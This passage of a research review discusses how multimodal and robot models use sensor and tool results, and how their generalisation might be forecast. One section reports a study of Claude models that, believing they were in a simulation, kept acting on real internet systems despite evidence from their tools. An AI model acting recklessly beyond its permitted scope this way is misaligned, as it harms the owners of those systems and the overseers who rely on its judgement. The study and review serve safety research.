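Before training, the average errors added up to 7.01 °C, so the answers may not have changed at all. After training, they added up to 5.28 °C, so the answers must have moved in the right direction by at least 0.72 °C on average, out of a possible 6 °C. The model became somewhat sensitive to temperature, but much of its improvement seems to come from better guesses about the usual temperature of a nose or forehead.

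### Touch and smell

Developers can attach a touch sensor in much the same way as ImageBind's thermal camera. Some touch sensors contain a tiny camera that films a soft pad from the inside as the pad presses against an object, so their output is a picture. An encoder can learn to match these pictures with photographs of the same objects. As with thermal pictures, this training does not reward the encoder for keeping information that only the new sensor provides, such as softness. A good test would therefore use objects that look alike but feel different, such as a ripe and an unripe avocado.

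Smell is harder to pair with photographs, which reveal little about most smells. An electronic nose typically produces a list of readings from several gas sensors. People tend to describe a smell by naming its source, such as coffee. A model trained on such labels might learn to name familiar sources without learning how smells resemble each other. Researchers could test this with mixtures, or with a smell whose usual source is absent.

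### Swapping what a tool returns

The most closely studied tool enlarges part of a picture. The model selects a region, gets a close-up of it (a crop), and then either selects another or answers. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the crops matter by replacing each one, while the models were working, with a crop from a random part of the same picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large pictures.

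| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, with a forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |

These accuracies show only the net effect, so a swap that corrected as many answers as it spoiled would leave them unchanged. Thyme's accuracy was bound to change little because the model used the tool only about once every ten questions. DeepEyes used it about once per question and still did just as well with random crops.

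The other three models often detected that a crop did not match their request and requested another, and many runs reached the 12-request limit without an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and required an answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73%, which means that running out of requests caused much of its apparent dependence on the crops.

Wang and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining drop to lost evidence, but that can probably explain less than half of it. With random crops and a forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B was 18 points less accurate than with real crops, whereas removing the tool lowered accuracy by only 7 points. The wrong crops must have misled or distracted the model as well. Black crops lowered accuracy much less than random ones, and the model still scored 62% even without a forced answer. In one example, it treated the black crop as a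 technical fault and went back to the original picture. A dependence check for tools therefore needs a plausible wrong result as well as an obviously broken one, and researchers have to count unanswered questions separately.

Researchers also have to decide whether to swap a result during the run or afterwards. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced crops in reasoning that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner had already written. Average accuracy on three benchmarks changed by less than 2 points, whereas inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered it by 3 to 13 points. This comparison may understate the crops' effect, because the models may already have written down what the real ones showed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping during the run, and still found small effects on most tests of the same two models.

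A small effect may also mean that the questions were too easy. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about details that nearly always take up less than 1% of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56% correctly with real crops and 12% with black ones. On V*, its accuracy fell only from 97% to 84%. The same model can therefore depend on a tool much more for one task than for another.

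### The effect of asking

Asking for a measurement can make a model more confident even if the result is useless. Wang and colleagues measured this with the gap between two probabilities:

g = P(correct answer) − P(likeliest wrong answer)

They calculated g before a request, after the real crop and after a random crop, and used the last two to isolate what the real crop had contributed:

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

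In DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so nearly all of the increase came from something other than the real crop's content, perhaps the model's own written prediction of what the crop would show. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 and 0.00, so the benefit came from the crop's content. But the model had usually reached the right answer before requesting a crop. When it had not, a real crop raised g by an average of 0.55.

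Wang and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because it typically rewards a correct answer whether or not the model used the crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, when they repeated DeepEyes' training. The model's accuracy without the tool rose from 72% to 83%. When a crop did not contain the object in question, the model claimed to see it 52% of the time at the start of training and 100% of the time at the end.

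A developer could try to correct this by rewarding a model for zooming in on the right place, as was done with another model, CodeV. CodeV almost never claimed to see an absent object, but it denied seeing the object in 88% of crops that did contain it. It would have scored very well on a test that used only crops without the object.

Zhao and colleagues trained their own model on questions that it could answer better with the right crop than without it. For 94.5% of crops, the model correctly judged whether the object was present. The choice of questions seems to have mattered less than a preliminary stage with only 1,000 examples, some of which showed how to recover from a crop that missed its target. A version trained without that stage claimed to see the object in 96% of the wrong crops, whereas one trained without the question selection and a related reward still judged 92% of crops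 correctly.

### Choosing what to measure

Some researchers on sensory substitution thought that users had to control the camera themselves to perceive objects, while Briscoe argued that control matters only for the information it provides. A model that uses a tool to crop a picture gets some of that information automatically, because its request specifies the region to crop. It would get the same information if someone else chose the region and told the model which part of the picture it was.

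Choosing crops well is useful. On VisualNeedle, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 4 crops per question and gained 40 percentage points from the tool, while GPT-5.4 used 11 and gained 17. A result can also guide the next choice. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes a model that inserts visual information from selected parts of an image into its reasoning. When the researchers swapped one of these insertions but kept the words in between the same, the model's next selection changed in 55 of 84 counting problems and 71 of 96 path-following problems.

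These results show that the content of a measurement can affect both an answer and the search for it, but not that the model has to choose the measurements itself. To test that, researchers could record the image crops requested in one run and give them, with their locations, to a second copy of the model that makes no requests. If both copies did equally well, the benefit would come from the information, as Briscoe's account predicts.

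Cropping also gives a model only limited control, since it just enlarges part of an existing picture. Siegle and Warren's participants could learn how far away a light was by pointing their sensor at it from a new position. A model with a thermal camera as a tool could similarly take a second reading after the stove has had time to cool. In the cold store, it could ask for the camera's temperature scale or measure an object whose temperature it already knows. A model that had only linked bright patches to the word "hot" would have no reason to make such requests, so an unprompted one would be good evidence that the model connects brightness to temperature.

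### Tool results that contradict the prompt

A tool's results can also conflict with the prompt's description of the model's situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines several such cases. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the Claude models to the real internet. The models' tools returned considerable evidence of this. In two of the three cases Anthropic studied closely, the models discounted or misread that evidence and continued to act on real systems. In the third, the model recognised that its target was real but assumed it was within the exercise's scope.

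Anthropic showed the same tool results to separate copies of one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Some difference is reasonable, because only the original model had been told that everything was simulated. A sensible observer who had been told this would need more evidence to conclude that the system was real, but would also let many small signs add up.

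The prompt alone does not explain the model's later actions. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Checking only the model's statements would have missed how little its actions changed, so tests of tool results need to record actions as well as answers.

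## Predicting how the model will generalize

A team cannot test its model in every kitchen, so the checks are useful mainly if they help predict what the model will do in untested conditions. Grounded concepts, in the working sense, generalise by definition, so to learn whether grounding predicts anything, researchers have to measure it in some conditions and use the result to forecast behaviour in others.

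### How to make a forecast

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses about what the model has learned that still fit the results of the checks.
2. Before testing, write down how often the model should succeed in a changed condition if each hypothesis is true, and which mistakes it should make.
3. Test the conditions in which these predictions differ most.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis H, then forecast the remaining conditions:

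P(success) = Σ P(H) · P(success given H)

Suppose the team with the thermal camera has four hypotheses. The model may link bright patches to the word "hot". It may read temperatures off a scale printed beside the picture. It may combine the picture with other evidence about temperature, such as what the user says, but use the result only to answer questions. Or it may combine the same evidence and use the result both to answer questions and to choose actions. The success rates in the table are invented.

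| Condition | Links brightness to "hot" | Reads the scale | Combines evidence, for answers only | Combines evidence, for answers and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kitchen pictures, same camera | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| New colour scale: hotter surfaces look darker | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New camera with a wider range: a 90 °C pan looks dark grey | 10% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Polished pan, just out of the oven, that looks cold | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
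| Robot must not hand that pan to a person | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

With the new colour scale, a model that follows brightness should be wrong nearly every time, while a confused model would be right about half the time, so the error rate helps show why a model failed. The polished pan tests whether the model can combine evidence as well as read the scale, because shiny metal gives a misleading camera reading and only the user's remark about the oven indicates that the pan is hot.

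If the team starts by giving each of the four hypotheses a probability of 25%, good results on ordinary kitchen pictures do not change these probabilities, since all four predict them. One correct answer with the new colour scale lowers the brightness hypothesis to about 2% and raises the others to 33% each. The probability that the model will get the polished pan right is then about 56%. If it does, the two hypotheses about combining evidence rise to 47% each. The probability that the robot will keep the pan away from people is still only 43%, because no test so far has involved an action.

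In practice the team should use many varied pictures, since twenty nearly identical ones provide little more evidence than one. A failure with the new camera would be ambiguous, because the encoder may be unable to process its pictures. To check for this, the team should also ask the model which of two patches is lighter. If the model does something that every hypothesis made unlikely, the list is probably missing a hypothesis.

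Such forecasts can succeed for mild changes. For example, Barua and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to some combinations of damaged inputs, and it predicted models' preferences in other combinations.

### Swapped instructions for a robot

Xie and Alanwar applied similar reasoning to two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. A robot that does the right task may be following the instruction, or it may be recognising the arrangement of objects and repeating the task it learned for that arrangement. Ordinary tests cannot separate these explanations, because the instructed task is the same as the learned one.

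The researchers therefore kept the scene but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there, a design they took from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). They recorded which task the robot completed first. They also made the instructions progressively harder to use by deleting words, scrambling letters or leaving the instruction out. In all, they ran 21,350 trials with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

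| Set of tasks | What identifies the task | Obeys a swapped instruction: OpenVLA-OFT | Obeys a swapped instruction: π0.5 | Does the intended task with a scrambled or missing instruction: OpenVLA-OFT | Same: π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the instruction | 97% | 97% | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Spatial | Where the objects start (all tasks share one goal) | No swap possible | No swap possible | 61–64% | 76–79% |
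| Object | The arrangement of objects, as well as the instruction | 0–1% | 28% | 97–100% | 62–72% |

Whether OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions depends on the scene. In the Goal tasks, it followed the instruction 67% of the time when 30% of the words were missing. Without a readable instruction, it did a default task, such as turning on the stove. In the Object tasks, it did the scene's own task on 97 to 100% of trials, even when the instruction named another object in plain view. A single version trained on all the task sets followed 98% of swapped instructions in Goal scenes and none in Object scenes.

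π0.5 was less consistent in the Object tasks. It obeyed the swapped instruction on 28% of trials, did the scene's own task on 30%, and did neither on 42%. Ordinary success rates hid all of this. With the usual instructions, π0.5 succeeds on about 99% of Object tasks.

The likely explanation resembles the one for models that ignore pictures. In the Spatial and Object tasks, the scene already identifies the task, so training hardly rewards a robot for using the words. Both models fit this explanation because they needed the instruction far more in the Goal tasks than in the other two sets. But it also implies that the Spatial and Object tasks should give similar results, and they did so, roughly, only for π0.5. It also doesn't explain why, in the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT stopped using the instruction while π0.5 kept using it badly. Xie and Alanwar attribute that difference to the two models'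 training.

### The coloured tag and modality competition

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make the instruction redundant in Goal tasks, where it had been essential. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, the model OpenVLA-OFT is based on, on 428 demonstrations of these tasks, with a small coloured square painted in a corner of every training picture. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the robot could have learned to follow the squares and ignore the words. They trained a control version the same way, but without the squares.

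The robot did not learn to use the square. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the robot followed the instruction on 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, the robot did the task indicated by the square on 7 to 8% of trials, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Removing or changing the square never made a difference of more than 5 percentage points. A forecast based only on which cues identified the task would have been wrong.

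The researchers suggest that the cause was modality competition, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved for a simple network. It has one small encoder for each of two inputs and adds their outputs to choose a class. Gradient descent trains both encoders together from small random weights. Let Γ measure how well an encoder has picked up the pattern that identifies a class. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

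Γ(next) = Γ + ηA · Γ^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant, and q, which is at least 3, depends on how the encoder responds to weak signals. The larger Γ already is, the faster it grows. Suppose q = 3, ηA = 1, and the encoders start at 0.012 and 0.010. The leader passes 1 after about 87 steps, when the other has reached only about 0.07. From then on, the leader fits the training data well enough that little error remains to teach the other encoder anything.

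The result can be a network that classifies every training example correctly but has learned almost nothing about a class from one of its inputs. If input r wins with probability p_r, and lacks the necessary information in a share μ_r of cases, the error on new examples is about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Suppose μ is 2% for one input and 6% for the other, and each input is equally likely to win. The error is then 4%, while a network trained on the better input alone would have an error of 2%.

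The theorem does not cover a large pretrained VLA. In the tag experiment, the instruction had an advantage because OpenVLA had already learned to use instructions, not because its random initial weights happened to favor them. The square may also have been too small, or the fine-tuning too limited, for the robot to learn it. In the Object tasks, the model relied on the arrangement over the instruction. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the vision encoder already representing arrangements well, which is plausible but explains the result only after the fact. To predict which cue a model will rely on, researchers could train one copy with only the first cue and another with only the second, and see which copy's error falls faster.

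The theory suggests that if the team trains the model on photographs and thermal pictures together, and flames or steam in the photographs nearly always reveal what is hot, the model may never learn to use the thermal encoder.

### Locating an object without reaching it

In the trials in which π0.5 completed neither task, it may have been using the instruction mainly to recall where the requested object had been in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded where the robot's gripper first closed in five of the Object tasks. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. When the researchers left the scene unchanged and requested a different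 object, π0.5 mostly went to where that object had been in training.

π0.5 had nevertheless located the object. Inside the network, attention from the object's name to the picture followed the object to its new position, which did not happen in two related models. To find out whether the robot used this information, Zhang and colleagues blocked one route through the network at a time. Blocking the route by which the words help to pick out the object in the picture reduced the number of trials in which the robot reached it from 29 to 0. (These figures use a stricter count than the 42 above.) Blocking the direct route from the words to the action raised it from 29 to 64.

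So π0.5 had information about where the object was and sometimes acted on it, but usually relied on a remembered location instead. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference. The robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials because it was where it had always been.

Forecasts based on a network's internal states can be wrong. Someone who had checked only whether the network located the moved object would have predicted success, and would usually have been wrong. Comparing the route through the picture with the direct route gave a better prediction. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the first route and weakened the second, without further training, success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

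### Why general agents must contain a world model

Some of the support for linking generalisation to representation is mathematical. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input, and for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

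Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.03 if it can handle 501. The method is to offer the agent choices between two goals. For example, one goal might be for a door to open at most k times in n pushes, and the other for it to open more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one goal to the other shows how likely the door is to open.

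In a small simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose actions partly at random.

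The theorem supports the claim that broad competence requires knowledge of the world, but predicting how a model will generalize means inferring what it will do from what it represents, and that inference can fail. π0.5 often located an object but reached elsewhere, and the transformer trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but did not use the underlying state in new tasks. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

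The theorem covers generalisation to new goals in the same environment, whereas a new camera or colour scale changes what the agent receives. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment, including causal knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that these theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment, while a real agent may have to work this out from experience.

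An exception is an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action. An observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Answering "hot" or "not hot" takes only one action, so the team would learn more from a task with several steps, such as waiting until a pan has cooled and then putting it in a plastic box.

### Explaining success by training coverage

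On the data-coverage account, a model succeeds when its training data include something similar enough, so predicting its success doesn't require knowing what its internal states represent. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) takes this account furthest. It proposes that diffusion policies, a common type of robot controller, find the training picture most like the current one and repeat the movements that went with it. When shown pictures of cats and dogs, one such controller still produced a sequence of movements from its training data. The paper offers an explicit lookup table as an alternative, which also raises a warning when the nearest training picture is too different.

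Lookup is not enough for some tasks. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), a controller that combined movements from the nearest training examples succeeded only 12% of the time at hanging up a tool, a task that requires precision. Learned controllers did much better.

The weaker claim, that coverage predicts success, has reasonable support. In *OpenRUA* (2026), the robot model GR00T N1.5 succeeded at 0.2% of a set of unfamiliar multi-step tasks, and at 42.1% after training on demonstrations of them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested a cheap robot arm with a ball placed in ten different positions. After 12 demonstrations, the arm tended to fail more often when the ball was further from any training position (a correlation of −0.53). With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within about 10 mm of a training position, and the relationship disappeared. Ten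 positions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the ball being partly out of view.

Robustness tests also show that a model can score much higher under familiar conditions than under altered ones. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the LIBERO tasks, including lighting and wording. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Newer models do better. One model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded at 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones without further training. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% with altered starting positions, but its method did not solve the problem of new viewpoints or large rearrangements.

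The account is hard to test unless its defenders say in advance what counts as similar. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick up five objects in five regions of a table, but showed it each object in only three of the regions. It succeeded 44% of the time with familiar pairings of object and region and never with new ones. It had seen every object and every region, so defenders could have predicted success on the new pairings by measuring coverage of objects and regions separately, or failure by measuring coverage of pairs.

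More data did not solve the problem when objects could be anywhere on the table. SmolVLA succeeded on 2% of trials after training on 100,000 demonstrations, and π0.5 succeeded on 6%. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that these models learn to grasp but not to connect the instruction with the right object. That conclusion fits the results on new pairings, where SmolVLA still grasped some object on 31% of trials. It fits less well when objects could be anywhere, because SmolVLA then grasped an object on only 12% of trials, so it was usually failing to grasp as well.

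### Different generalisation from the same data

If coverage alone determines success, models trained on the same data should generalise equally well, whereas they could differ if grounding also matters. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a robot model that learns to predict both future video frames and actions. Both had the same starting network, data and amount of training, but only one version let the part that chooses actions use the network's representation of the future.

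| Test | With access to the future representation | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Training on 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New kinds of task, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New kinds of task, after training on video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The two versions perform almost identically on the original tasks but very differently when conditions change. The last two rows show that training data matter too. Even the better version almost always failed at new kinds of task until it had trained on video of them, but only that version could use the video to act successfully.

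This is good evidence that coverage is not the complete explanation, but it does not show that the better model generates a picture of what will happen and then acts on it. A single pass through the video network gave nearly all the benefit, while the input representing the future was still pure noise. The action part seems to have benefited from what the video network had learned about how scenes change, without needing a clear picture of the future. Coverage limits what a model can learn, and the connections between its parts affect how much of that learning influences its actions.

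### Forecasting unsafe behaviour

A safety assessor may want to know whether a model that identifies a hazard in a test will also deal with it when deployed. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens. In one test the models had to identify the hazards, and in another they had to deal with them while doing a household task. The table shows three models' results for fire hazards.

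| Model | Names the hazard, from pictures | Deals with it, from pictures | Names it, with a written description too | Deals with it, with a written description too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 7% | 100% | 34% |

A forecast based on the models' answers would have been far too optimistic. The written description helped a great deal, even though the models could already name the hazard from the pictures alone. This suggests the pictures gave them enough information to answer correctly but had too little influence on their plans.

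Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave a model credit for dealing with a hazard only if it chose one particular action. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested on only 100 examples, and newer models may do better. The gap can also run in the opposite direction. From pictures alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the risk of food spoiling half the time but always dealt with it, perhaps because the right action was a normal part of the task.

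Models fail at different points in other benchmarks. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested sixteen models and found a gap between judging risks correctly and producing workable responses. In *IS-Bench* (2025), the main problem was that models did not notice the risks. Reminding them to consider safety helped, but they then completed fewer tasks.

Internal states can be misleading here as well. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed videos of household accidents to three VLAs. The models' internal states changed most sharply when the harm became visible, but in most tests their first movements were towards the danger. Much of the internal change came from movement in the video, and the researchers did not compare the models' movements with those in safe scenes, so the results do not show that the models recognised the danger and ignored it.

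The checks could give an assessor more specific warnings if they record actions as well as answers. If swapping the thermal picture changes what a robot says about a pan but not whether it picks the pan up, the robot will probably ignore its thermal sensor when deployed. If it follows a cheerful instruction to clear the table despite a thermal reading that shows the pan is hot, it may burn someone even though it uses the sensor in other situations. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which a robot with a thermal camera has to tell hot objects from cold ones that look the same in ordinary pictures. The paper also reports an experiment that altered the model's attention and found that it relied on heat rather than on familiar positions.

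Evidence that such methods can forecast behaviour is limited. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.983 with the real success rates of six robot models. But the simulator was given each robot's actions, so it predicted their consequences rather than which actions the robot would choose. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a probe that uses OpenVLA's internal states to predict failure up to 15 steps ahead. Such monitors can detect a failure before it is visible, but developers have to refit them for each robot model. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) comes closer to the procedure above, because it edits a robot's camera images to imitate new conditions and uses signs of abnormality to forecast the robot's performance.

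None of these studies tests whether checks for grounding predict behaviour better than similarity to the training data does. Researchers could take several models with the same training data, score each on the checks, and measure how far each new condition is from that data. Before running the tests, they would publish one forecast based on distance alone and another that also uses the scores. If the second forecast was more accurate, especially about which models would fail in the same condition, the checks would have predictive value beyond that of distance.
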